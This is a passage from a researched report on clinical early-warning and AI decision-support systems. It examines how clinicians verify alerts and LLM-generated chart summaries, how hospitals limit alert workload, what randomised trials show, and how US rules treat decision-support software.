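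Of the sentences generated by a model trained on medical material, 61.7% were faithful to the source. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised this to 72.6%. In every 100 sentences, about 38 were unfaithful. The software flagged 20 sentences, about 16 of them unfaithful, and missed the other 22 unfaithful ones. A clinician who reviewed only the flagged sentences would waste little effort but miss more than half of the errors. For a general-purpose model, the scores separated faithful from unfaithful sentences not much better than chance (an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the medical model). Both models were small, and a larger one would probably make fewer errors. The test used stored dialogues and radiology reports, so it didn't measure how clinicians would respond to the flags.

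What a link to a source shows depends on how the tool made it. Scout, a chart-search tool built at Duke, retrieves passages first and then writes an answer from them. An interface called click-to-inspect adds links after the summary is written. It converts each sentence of the summary and the original note into a list of numbers, then links each summary sentence to the note sentence whose numbers are most alike. Its developers classed a match as verified if the similarity was at least 0.70 on a scale where 1 is identical. A high score doesn't show that the note supports the summary, because "chest infection likely" and "chest infection unlikely" could score as close matches.

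### When every cited fact is true

Suppose Mrs Adler has no infection, but her doctor receives a sepsis alert with four pieces of evidence, all of which are in her chart.

| Cited evidence | What else explains it | Where the chart records this |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse of 118 at two o'clock | She walked down the corridor at ten to two | Physiotherapist's entry |
| Breathing rate of 22 | The walk, and fluid on her lungs from heart failure | Physiotherapist's entry and this morning's X-ray report |
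| Raised white-cell count at six o'clock | She takes steroid tablets, which can raise the count | Drug chart |
| "Possible chest infection", linked to yesterday's progress note | The X-ray showed no pneumonia | This morning's X-ray report |

Her doctor could confirm all four items in about a minute. He would find no mistake and might well become more confident in a wrong warning.

To find the error, he has to read three parts of the chart that the alert does not cite. That could take five or ten minutes, and he has no obvious reason to start once he has confirmed the cited facts. The display selects evidence that raised the score, so it leaves out facts that count against sepsis. A trend would have helped with the pulse but not with the X-ray. A confidence value might have been high, because four separate signs suggested sepsis.

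Software could display evidence for and against a diagnosis. COMPOSER-LLM already ranks sepsis against conditions such as heart failure before it alerts, and showing that ranking would at least give the doctor another diagnosis to consider. None of these displays helps when a model misses a patient, because the doctor has no alert to open.

### Explanations attached to wrong advice

The best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's errors is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which used chest X-rays. The study recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who look after inpatients in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Each participant saw two written cases without AI and six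 with a model's ratings. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the ratings.

The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heatmap highlighted bone, which loses density with age, instead of the lungs.

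Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change in percentage points when they saw a model's ratings.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost about 11 points when they used the biased model, and showing them heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points. That gain could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is possible, but clinicians who saw a heatmap still did clearly worse than they had without AI.

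To use such a heatmap, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, notice that they are in the wrong place, work out that the bones indicate age, and then disregard the rating. A sepsis alert that listed "age 82" would remove some of those steps. But age is a risk factor for sepsis, so a doctor might see it listed and not realise that the model was giving it far too much weight.

Explanations have also made little difference to treatment decisions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for 16 sepsis patients described on a computer. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the factors behind it. Compared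 with no advice, the recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the recommendation with factors shifted it by 85 ml an hour.

Doctors took 83 seconds per case with the list, 79 with the recommendation alone and 83 with no advice, so the four-second difference means little. They may have read the list quickly or ignored it. Several commented that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers did not plant dangerous recommendations, so the experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors and how fast they worked, but not whether they detected errors.

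A later experiment did include dangerous advice and recorded where doctors looked. It is the simulated intensive-care ward in which doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking worked. Each recommendation came with four explanations:

- the most important factors
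- the predicted effect on the patient's chance of dying
- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- three similar past cases from the training data

The doctors' extra attention to unsafe advice went mostly to the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but this difference could be due to chance. The study included so few doctors that it could easily have missed a real difference.

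In a 2025 report on the doctors' decisions in the same experiment, Festor and colleagues found that requests for a senior or second opinion rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Doctors who doubted the advice seem to have turned to a colleague instead of the explanations.

The doctors could reject most of the unsafe doses without an explanation because the doses were extreme. Clinicians needed more help with the X-ray errors, which were more plausible, but heatmaps provided little. Neither experiment tested whether listing the factors behind a sepsis alert helps clinicians when the alert is moderately wrong, which is the case that matters most on a ward.

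These experiments predate the generated recommendations that doctors now see. In the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, showing doctors the model's benchmark accuracy and traffic-light ratings improved their scores. Telling doctors which advice to doubt may therefore help more than explaining how a model reached it. This comparison is loose because the trials used different tasks, doctors and measures of success.

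### What TREWS users said about trust

Clinicians who use a sepsis system every day may not much want case-by-case explanations. Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital who had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the model. Most could not say how it differed from the older rule-based alert, except that it used more measurements, and some wrongly believed it also checked each value against a fixed limit.

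This did not worry them. Some were curious about the model, but they did not think knowing its reasoning about a particular patient would change their decisions. One physician thought it was enough to know that TREWS was a machine-learning tool that did data mining. Clinicians also had too little time to explore the display of important factors.

Clinicians had learned to trust TREWS in other ways. They watched how it behaved with different patients, listened to colleagues and department heads who recommended it, and asked about the studies behind it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled his own. They also valued being able to question the developers about design choices and have alerts adjusted.

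Trust of this kind helps clinicians decide whether to take a system's alerts seriously in general, but it doesn't help them tell which alert is wrong. For that, the physicians relied on seeing the patient, and when they disagreed with TREWS they followed their own judgement. When asked what would persuade them to treat a patient who had no symptoms yet, they suggested evidence from clinical trials, or having seen patients develop sepsis after someone dismissed the alert, and did not ask for a fuller explanation.

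The interviews recorded only opinions, so they can't show whether reading the factors would have changed decisions. Opinions at this hospital were also likely to be favourable, because staff used TREWS a great deal and had helped to refine it, and some of the researchers had developed it.

### Citations in generated text

A summary written by a language model needs a different kind of check, because each sentence could contain its own error. At Duke, clinicians can ask a software tool called Scout questions in ordinary language, and it searches the patient's notes, test results and uploaded documents for answers. Each claim has a citation, and for notes, an "evidence card" shows the passage that Scout used.

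In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. Each participant completed a realistic task, such as preparing a patient's case for a cancer meeting, on ten charts. They used Scout for five charts and the ordinary record alone for the other five, in random order. The researchers asked them to verify their work when they used Scout. A senior physician then scored each result without knowing whether the participant had used Scout.

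| Measure | Record alone | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Perceived workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Difference in accuracy score (0–10) | | 0.20 higher, possibly by chance |
| Difference in completeness score (0–10) | | 0.84 higher |

Participants worked over a third faster with Scout, without a noticeable loss of quality, but rated their own performance about 5 points lower out of 100. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because people feel surer of facts they have found themselves, and because the participants had little practice with the tool.

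The trial measured speed, workload and the quality of the finished work, but not error detection. The researchers did not plant errors, and the accuracy score is the same whether a participant corrected a mistake or Scout never made it. The main results also don't include how often participants opened citations.

In a separate check, an automated reviewer split Scout's answers for five patients into 187 claims, or about 37 per patient. At ten seconds a citation, checking all 37 would take about six minutes, as long as participants spent on a whole case. If those answers were typical, participants must have checked only some of the claims.

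People then reviewed the 187 claims by hand and found six without proper support. Two of the six were true but lacked a suitable citation. The others included outdated information that a newer record contradicted, and symptoms listed under the wrong heading. Scout made no claim without related material in the chart, so this small sample had none of the errors that a link exposes most easily. It did have outdated information, like the progress note in Mrs Adler's alert. If the doctor opened that citation, he would see a genuine sentence, and he would have to notice the date and look for a newer record to catch the error.

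Click-to-inspect is meant to make each check faster. When a clinician clicks a sentence in a summary, the original note opens beside it at the matching sentence, which is highlighted. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tried this with 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors. The participants reviewed summaries of two invented patients in half-hour video sessions between November 2023 and January 2024.

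Participants gave the interface an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and several said it saved them from scrolling through long notes. The study recorded only their opinions of it. Parambath and colleagues state that they did not measure how long verification took, how accurate it was, or whether anyone caught an unsupported statement. They did not compare the interface with another one, and all three hold shares in the company that developed it.

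The participants chose to check sentences that seemed important or unexpected. This is sensible when time is limited, but it misses errors that look ordinary, such as a mistaken mention of a possible chest infection in a 76-year-old with a fast breathing rate.

### How often clinicians open the evidence

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a 2026 survey in which 77% of clinicians said they verify AI output, mostly by consulting a trusted database or clicking on citations. Wolters Kluwer owns UpToDate, one of the databases it names, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also doesn't show how often clinicians check, and someone who looks up one answer in twenty could truthfully say they verify AI output. In the same survey, 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's clinical validity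 without consulting an outside source, which would give them a reason not to open many citations.

Researchers who watch clinicians at work see less checking. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians thought aloud as they worked through complex invented cases with a language model. They typically scanned the answer for one detail that confirmed what they already thought, then moved on. They also disliked probabilities and having to go through several screens to find information, which suggests they may not make much use of confidence values or of citations that take many clicks to reach.

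The clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers changed the task. Five had to write a referral note to a specialist and give it to the model, which made them set out the case before they saw an answer. Visual layouts of the model's reasoning also made it easier to compare and criticise options. A study of twelve people can't establish how common quick scanning is, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual.

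Few studies log whether clinicians open the cited evidence. The closest example is the Australian prescribing experiment, in which students opened the drug reference for about half of the wrongly flagged medicines and often made the error anyway. A record that someone opened a citation is therefore weak evidence that they checked the advice successfully.

None of these studies reports how often clinicians open the evidence behind an early-warning alert. A hospital could count clicks, but the count would be hard to interpret. TREWS lists its factors on the alert page, so a doctor can read them without another click. A doctor who skipped the list and went straight to the patient's bedside would look careless in the log, even though examining the patient is the most thorough check.

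## Ways to keep checking feasible

Hospitals have tried four ways to fit checking alerts into the time staff have. They send fewer alerts, design alerts that staff are willing to answer, employ nurses specifically to review them, or send them directly to a team that can treat the patient. Several large programmes report fewer deaths, but there is much less evidence on how well staff checked the alerts.

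### Sending fewer alerts

Raising the threshold requires almost no resources and takes effect immediately, but the system then misses more deteriorating patients. The table shows this tradeoff for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. It assumes that the model has an AUC of 0.82, the figure for the Kaiser Permanente system described below, and that risk scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients who deteriorate and patients who don't.

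| Deteriorations caught | Alerts | Correct alerts | Patients missed | False alerts avoided per extra patient missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 349 | 40 (11%) | 10 | |
| 60% | 171 | 30 (18%) | 20 | 17 |
| 40% | 78 | 20 (26%) | 30 | 8 |
| 20% | 26 | 10 (38%) | 40 | 4 |

With the first increase in the threshold, the system sends half as many alerts and misses ten more patients. If a check takes ten minutes, this increase saves nearly three hours of checking for each extra patient missed, while the last increase saves only about 40 minutes. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, but each further increase commonly saves less work per missed patient. Ward staff will notice some of the missed patients anyway, so the harm depends on how closely staff are watching their patients.

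A better model can reduce alerts without missing as many cases, though a very large reduction needs checking for lost relevant alerts. Sheba Medical Center in Israel replaced rule-based drug alerts with a machine-learning system called MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedAware sent close to 100 times fewer alerts, and that they were five times more clinically relevant. Suppose the old system sent 10,000 alerts, of which 1,000 (10%) were relevant. The new system would send 100, of which 50 were relevant, so 95% of the relevant alerts would be lost. This could still be an improvement if doctors had been ignoring nearly all of the old alerts, or if the new system finds errors that the rules missed.

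Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. Duke's deterioration system updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff when it is too high, then holds back further pages about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. The pause gives staff time to collect new data. But, as at Tufts, muting can hide a later, correct alert. If the system paged a doctor about Mrs Adler's walk at 2:15, staff would get no more pages about her until 8:15. A hospital could reduce this risk by ending the pause early if her score rose well above the level the doctor had dismissed.

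### Abstaining when the data are unfamiliar

COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, produces no score for some patients. The software converts a patient's data into a compact set of numbers and compares them with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the patient is not similar enough to either group, the software labels the case indeterminate.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested this on records from emergency departments and intensive care units at two health systems. In the emergency departments, the software labelled 14% to 16% of readings from patients without sepsis as indeterminate, compared with 7% to 10% of readings around the onset of sepsis. For about 1% of patients with sepsis, every reading in that period was indeterminate, so the model could not have produced an alert.

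At an emergency department outside the health system that supplied the training data, COMPOSER produced 0.038 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.172 for a simpler neural network. For 20 patients, that is less than one false alarm an hour instead of about three and a half. Abstention may not explain the whole difference, because COMPOSER also processes missing data differently. Positive predictive value rose only from 13.0% to 13.4%. With sensitivity fixed at 80%, a 78% fall in false alarms should have raised it much more, so the two measures probably count alarms differently.

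Staff may not notice when the model abstains. On the San Diego screens, only a high score triggers an alert, so a nurse sees no alert whether the model rated the patient low-risk or returned an indeterminate result. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what staff should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest recommending extra blood tests when data are missing, and tracking how often indeterminate results appear as a sign that the model needs retraining.

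COMPOSER created little work for nurses in practice. The two San Diego emergency departments see about 100,000 patients a year, and Boussina and colleagues counted an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. If each check took ten minutes, a nurse would spend about 16 minutes a month checking alerts. The hospitals limited the number of alerts partly by not sending them once staff had started the sepsis bundle.

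The same team compared patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the alerts began with those in the 145 days afterwards:

| | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5,065 | | 1,152 |
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The reported benefit is the gap of 1.9 percentage points between the last two columns (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives in five months. The death rate actually fell by 0.8 points. The rest of the gap, more than half, comes from a statistical forecast that the rate would have risen, based on earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients. Deaths fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other.

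Alerts can also change which patients are counted as having sepsis. The study counted patients who had blood cultures and at least four days of antibiotics, and their number rose from 7.2 a day before the alerts to 7.9 a day afterwards. Suppose 103 of every 1,000 such patients died before, and alerts then led doctors to treat another 110 mild cases, of whom two died. The death rate would fall from 10.3% to 9.5% even though the alerts saved no one. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because patients in the two periods had similar organ-failure scores and other illnesses, and sepsis may be more common in winter, which would also raise the count. But comparing death rates before and after the alerts cannot rule it out.

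Boussina and colleagues also found that patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse answered that a doctor would be told immediately. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, their model predicts 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics after that answer and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Nurses presumably chose the first answer for patients who looked more obviously infected, and doctors would have treated those patients faster anyway. The study did not measure the harm to patients without sepsis who received antibiotics because of an alert.

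### Alerts that staff answer

Staff ignore many early-warning alerts, but they answered most of those from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and sent 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, but cautions that the two systems differ in many ways, including their training data and the support they had from hospitals.

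An alert counted as evaluated once someone recorded an answer on the TREWS page. Clinicians answered 53% of alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and another 16% later. They never answered the remaining 11%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and dismissed the rest, so they weren't accepting every alert. But Mrs Adler's alert would count as evaluated whether a doctor had examined her, read her notes or glanced at the score before answering, and the record doesn't show which.

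The totals also raise the question of how accurate the answers were. By these percentages, clinicians confirmed about 10,700 alerts. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that the researchers, looking back through the records, counted only 9,805 cases of sepsis at these hospitals, and that TREWS had flagged 82% of them, or about 8,000. Unless many patients had more than one confirmed alert, clinicians confirmed at least 2,600 alerts for patients whom the researchers did not count as septic. The totals don't show whether those clinicians recognised real infections that the researchers' definition left out or accepted false alerts.

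Patients had better outcomes when clinicians responded to alerts promptly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter, and *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower.

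However, every patient in this comparison had set off an alert, and the comparison is between those whose alerts were confirmed quickly and those whose alerts were confirmed late, dismissed or left unanswered. Sepsis is easy to confirm in a patient with a fever, a cough and low blood pressure, but when it looks like heart failure it is easy to dismiss and also harder to treat. Quick answers may also be more common on well-staffed shifts, when patients get better care in general. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were and how they presented, but hospital records contain little about how obvious a diagnosis was or how busy the ward was.

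A more extreme version of this problem affects *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, which compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whom they did not. Cardiac arrests on the ward occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, might fall into the second group. Patients had to stay well long enough to receive a response, so the group that received one would have a lower arrest rate even if the response did nothing.

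A likely reason clinicians answered TREWS so often is that it raised fewer alerts. It alerted on about 7% of encounters, whereas the first Epic model flagged 18% of stays at Michigan, although the two studies counted visits differently. Its developers suggest that showing which factors had triggered an alert helped, but this is a less likely reason, because clinicians interviewed at one of its hospitals said they had little time to look at those factors. More of the alerts were also worth answering. The developers achieved this partly by delaying alerts until there were signs of organ dysfunction, which gave clinicians somewhat less warning, and by revising the system with the staff who used it. A hospital that buys the finished software will probably have to repeat some of that revision work.

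The developers also have an interest in the results. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins led the TREWS project and was senior author of the main studies. Hospitals get the system through a company, Bayesian Health. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in 2026, and Legal Reader reports that hospitals using it may qualify for additional Medicare and Medicaid payments. Legal Reader also repeats an estimate that sepsis deaths fell by 20% at hospitals using the system. That figure probably comes from comparing prompt responses to alerts with other responses. If so, it does not measure a fall in any hospital's total deaths.

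### Nurses who review alerts full time

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor scores every eligible ward patient in its northern California hospitals once an hour. Kaiser Permanente decided to show the results to specially trained nurses in another location and not to show the alerts to ward staff. Its *Nursing Annual 2017* (2018) describes these nurses as critical-care nurses with at least a master's degree.

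When a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%, a remote nurse reads the chart and calls the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who assesses the patient and contacts the doctor. The doctor can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then follows the chart to check that hospital staff complete the agreed steps. The nurse already looking after five patients doesn't have to do the chart review or the bedside assessment.

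*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A hospital with 500 inpatients would get about 14 alerts a day, compared with 45 at the pre-pandemic rate for the first Epic sepsis model. At the threshold that keeps alerts this low, the model catches only 49% of deteriorations.

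The remote service is efficient because hospitals share reviewers. *What do we do after the pilot is done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that the programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals. That is about 44 a day. If the first look at a chart takes ten minutes, a single nurse on duty around the clock would spend only about 30% of the time on first looks, leaving plenty of time to follow up earlier patients. A separate reviewer at each hospital would get only about two alerts a day.

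Ten minutes is still an assumption, but Bonesteel and colleagues report times for a similar task. Nurses searching records for signs of harm took about 20 minutes per record without help, and about four and a half minutes when software from Pascal Metrics had picked out the relevant events. Judging from a chart whether a patient is about to deteriorate could well take longer than confirming an event that has already happened.

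The rapid-response nurses cost more than the remote ones. Each hospital has one on duty day and night, without assigned patients. Covering that post takes about five full-time nurses, so 21 hospitals need roughly 100, though some hospitals may already have had them. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals may not be able to copy the programme.

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers could therefore compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals where the system was running with similar patients at hospitals that did not have it yet, either during the rollout or before it.

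| Patients who reached the alert threshold | System not yet working | System working |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 28,462 | 15,487 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 20.4% | 15.8% |

After adjustment for age, severity of illness and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower when the system was in use (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Hospitals started using it at different times, so a general improvement in care across California is a less likely explanation than in a simple before-and-after study. A nurse who answers an alert about one patient has to leave another, so the researchers also checked for harm to patients who never reached the alert threshold and found that their death rate was no higher.

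The reason fewer patients died is less clear. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or which treatments they gave, but they could not reconstruct exactly what clinicians did after each alert. Kaiser had trained staff, standardised its response teams and reorganised palliative care at the same time, so the researchers cannot rule out that a broad change in culture reduced deaths.

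Like any chart reviewer, the remote nurses could not see the red skin on Mrs Adler's arm. If a remote nurse read about the walk and decided not to call, the ward would never know about the alert. That is a serious drawback of shielding ward staff. But sending alerts directly to ward staff can be worse, because an alert they disregard doesn't help the patient either. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of NEWS, in which frontline nurses largely ignored the score and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed.

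### Alerts that go straight to the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, removed the chart reviewer and had the software alert the rapid-response team directly, rather than the patient's own doctor or nurse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. It first tested the Epic Deterioration Index at its main hospital in 2023, where the alerts were too sensitive. The hospital then created three bands: green for scores up to 30, yellow for 31 to 59, and red for 60 and above.

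Nahass and colleagues published the results from 11 of the group's hospitals in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They studied 23,132 patients whose scores put them at high risk. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) gives these figures:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid-response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjusting for differences in risk between the two groups and by 18% after, so part of the apparent improvement came from having patients who were less likely to die.

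The remaining effect is still surprisingly large. An 18% fall in the odds of death would mean about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, while the team attended about 122 more of these patients per 1,000. If the extra calls alone explained the benefit, roughly one in four would have saved a life, which seems too high. Faster calls to patients the team would have seen anyway may also have helped. The researchers attribute the result to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. Their study cannot separate the effects of these changes or show how many patients would have died at the same hospitals without any of them.

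Sending alerts to the team only changes who checks them. After the change, 62.5% of high-risk stays still had no team activation, so somebody was presumably reviewing notifications and deciding that many did not need a full response. That person is a critical-care specialist, who is probably better than a ward nurse at recognising a patient in danger but has never met the patient. In Mrs Adler's case, the team might not know about the physiotherapist's visit, but a nurse who came to her bed could find the infected drip site.

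The team's time is also limited. If an activation occupies two people for half an hour, the increase at RWJBarnabas amounts to 122 hours of staff time per 1,000 high-risk stays. That would be little time to spend to save 33 lives, but the work falls on a few people, who may have to leave one emergency for another. A hospital group with small teams could end up moving the backlog from the wards to those teams.

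Stanford used the same Epic index. Gallo and colleagues studied 9,938 patients there and found that the alert and a huddle between nurse and doctor reduced escalations (team activations, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points. Stanford treated an activation as a sign that earlier care had failed, whereas RWJBarnabas wanted the alert to trigger activations. A hospital therefore can't judge an alert by the number of activations unless it has decided whether they are a bad outcome or the intended response.

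The Stanford study has a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison because it compared patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. A patient who scores 66 is much like one who scores 64, except that the first sets off an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is good evidence that the alert and the huddle caused it. The method measures the effect only near the threshold, and the benefit could be larger or smaller for a patient who scores 90.

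### What randomised trials add

In a before-and-after study, a trend, a change in the patients or a simultaneous improvement in care can look like the effect of an alert. Random assignment avoids most of these problems because the same changes affect both groups. Randomised trials are scarce, and their results are more mixed than those of the large programmes.

In the SCREEN trial (Arabi and colleagues, 2024), 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order. The alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. In a trial by Wilson and colleagues (2021) at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, doctors saw a pop-up alert for a randomly chosen half of the patients with acute kidney injury.

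The table lists these alongside four other trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the two emergency department trials, NEJM Journal Watch describes the trial based on nursing records, and Escobar and colleagues describe the trial by Kollef and colleagues.

| What the trial tested | Patients | Result with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN: simple sepsis alert on wards | About 60,000 | Risk of death in hospital within 90 days 15% lower |
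| Wilson: pop-up for kidney injury | 6,030 | No overall change in worsening injury, dialysis or death |
| Kollef: deterioration alerts to a rapid-response team | | Shorter stays, no change in deaths or intensive care admissions |
| Machine-learned score from nursing records, 74 units | About 60,000 | Deaths 0.55%, compared with 0.95% |
| Sepsis flag plus a message to a pharmacist | 598 | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 |
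| Machine-learned sepsis alert in a Thai hospital | 574 | Antibiotics within an hour for 68.4%, compared with 60.1% |

SCREEN and the trial based on nursing records show that alerts can reduce deaths. In SCREEN, doctors ordered more lactate tests and fluids after alerts, so they were evidently responding. A simple score was enough, which suggests that getting doctors to respond may matter more than using the most accurate model. RWJBarnabas also reported fewer deaths with an index that had performed worse than a hand-calculated NEWS in the comparison of six scores. The alerts in the trial based on nursing records may have worked differently, by turning what nurses had already noticed into a warning that doctors would see.

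Wilson's trial shows that an accurate alert does not necessarily help patients. The software sent an alert only when a blood test met the standard definition of kidney injury, so there were few false alarms in the usual sense. Patients in the alert group did no better on average. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of them died, compared with 8.6% of those whose doctors saw no alert. Nobody has established why, and a difference confined to two of six hospitals could be due to chance. But a before-and-after study might have missed it entirely, particularly if deaths had been falling for other reasons.

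Kollef's trial is the closest to the RWJBarnabas study, since both tested automatic alerts to a rapid-response team. It found no reduction in deaths, though it was much smaller and used an older model, so it may have missed a real benefit. The RWJBarnabas study is the best evidence for automatic escalation, but its design cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of everything else the hospitals changed. The randomised evidence does not yet show that notifying the team saves lives by itself.

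These trials also do not show which design is better. They compared an alert with no alert or with usual care. None compared remote reviewers with ward nurses, or a high threshold with a low one. Their main results did not measure whether staff had checked an alert before acting, and deaths could fall whether staff check alerts carefully or treat nearly everyone the software flags.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* sets out a 2026 plan for another trial, which may provide better evidence. Sites would switch on the alerts in random order. The rollout at Kaiser was similar, but only the first three hospitals started in random order, and practical needs decided the order of the rest. Hospitals that can't equip every ward at once could draw lots to decide which wards go first, at little extra cost.

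### Language models as a first reviewer

A language model could do the remote nurse's first job by reading the notes and deciding which alerts a person should see. COMPOSER-LLM does something similar when a sepsis score falls in an uncertain range. But its silent test in San Diego could not show whether patients benefited or whether staff checked the remaining alerts more carefully.

Using a language model to screen alerts could greatly reduce the number that staff receive. In the NEWS example, 318 of 1,000 stays set off an alert, and 39 of those alerts were correct. Suppose a language model dismissed three-quarters of the false alerts and a tenth of the correct ones. Staff would receive about 105 alerts instead of 318, and the share that were correct would rise from one in eight to one in three. Among its roughly 213 dismissals, the model would also have dismissed alerts for four patients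 who went on to deteriorate. These error rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own.

Somebody then has to check the language model's decisions. A nurse who receives an alert can discover that the model was wrong to pass it on, but nobody is notified when it wrongly dismisses one. Asking staff to read all 213 dismissed charts would restore most of the work the model had saved, so a hospital could realistically review only a sample.

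The hospital can also check what happened to the patients whose alerts were dismissed. Staff never saw those alerts, so they did not treat anyone because of them, and a later transfer to intensive care is fairly good evidence of a missed case. But this check comes too late to help the patient concerned, and counting transfers would miss someone who deteriorated and recovered on the ward.

Using a second language model to check the first would help only if the two made different mistakes, and both would read the same chart. If yesterday's progress note mentions a possible chest infection and nobody has recorded the state of Mrs Adler's arm, both models could give the same wrong source of infection, or both could report no infection. Their agreement might also make the doctor more confident and less likely to examine her. A reviewer who examines her has information that neither model has, so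 the time a language model saves on charts would be best spent examining patients.

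## What law and professional rules require

A duty to verify is a clinician's legal or professional obligation to check a system's output before relying on it. Few written rules impose this duty on the nurse or doctor who receives an early-warning alert. Most rules on medical AI apply to the company that makes the software or the hospital that uses it. A clinician's own obligations come mainly from professional standards and negligence law, under which checking an alert matters as part of giving the patient proper care.

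### When US law exempts decision support

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

The current text dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. That version no longer treated time pressure as a reason to fail the third of the four criteria below, but the National Law Review noticed that one reference to it remained. The revision note in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, describes the 29 January change as a minor correction that deleted the leftover wording.

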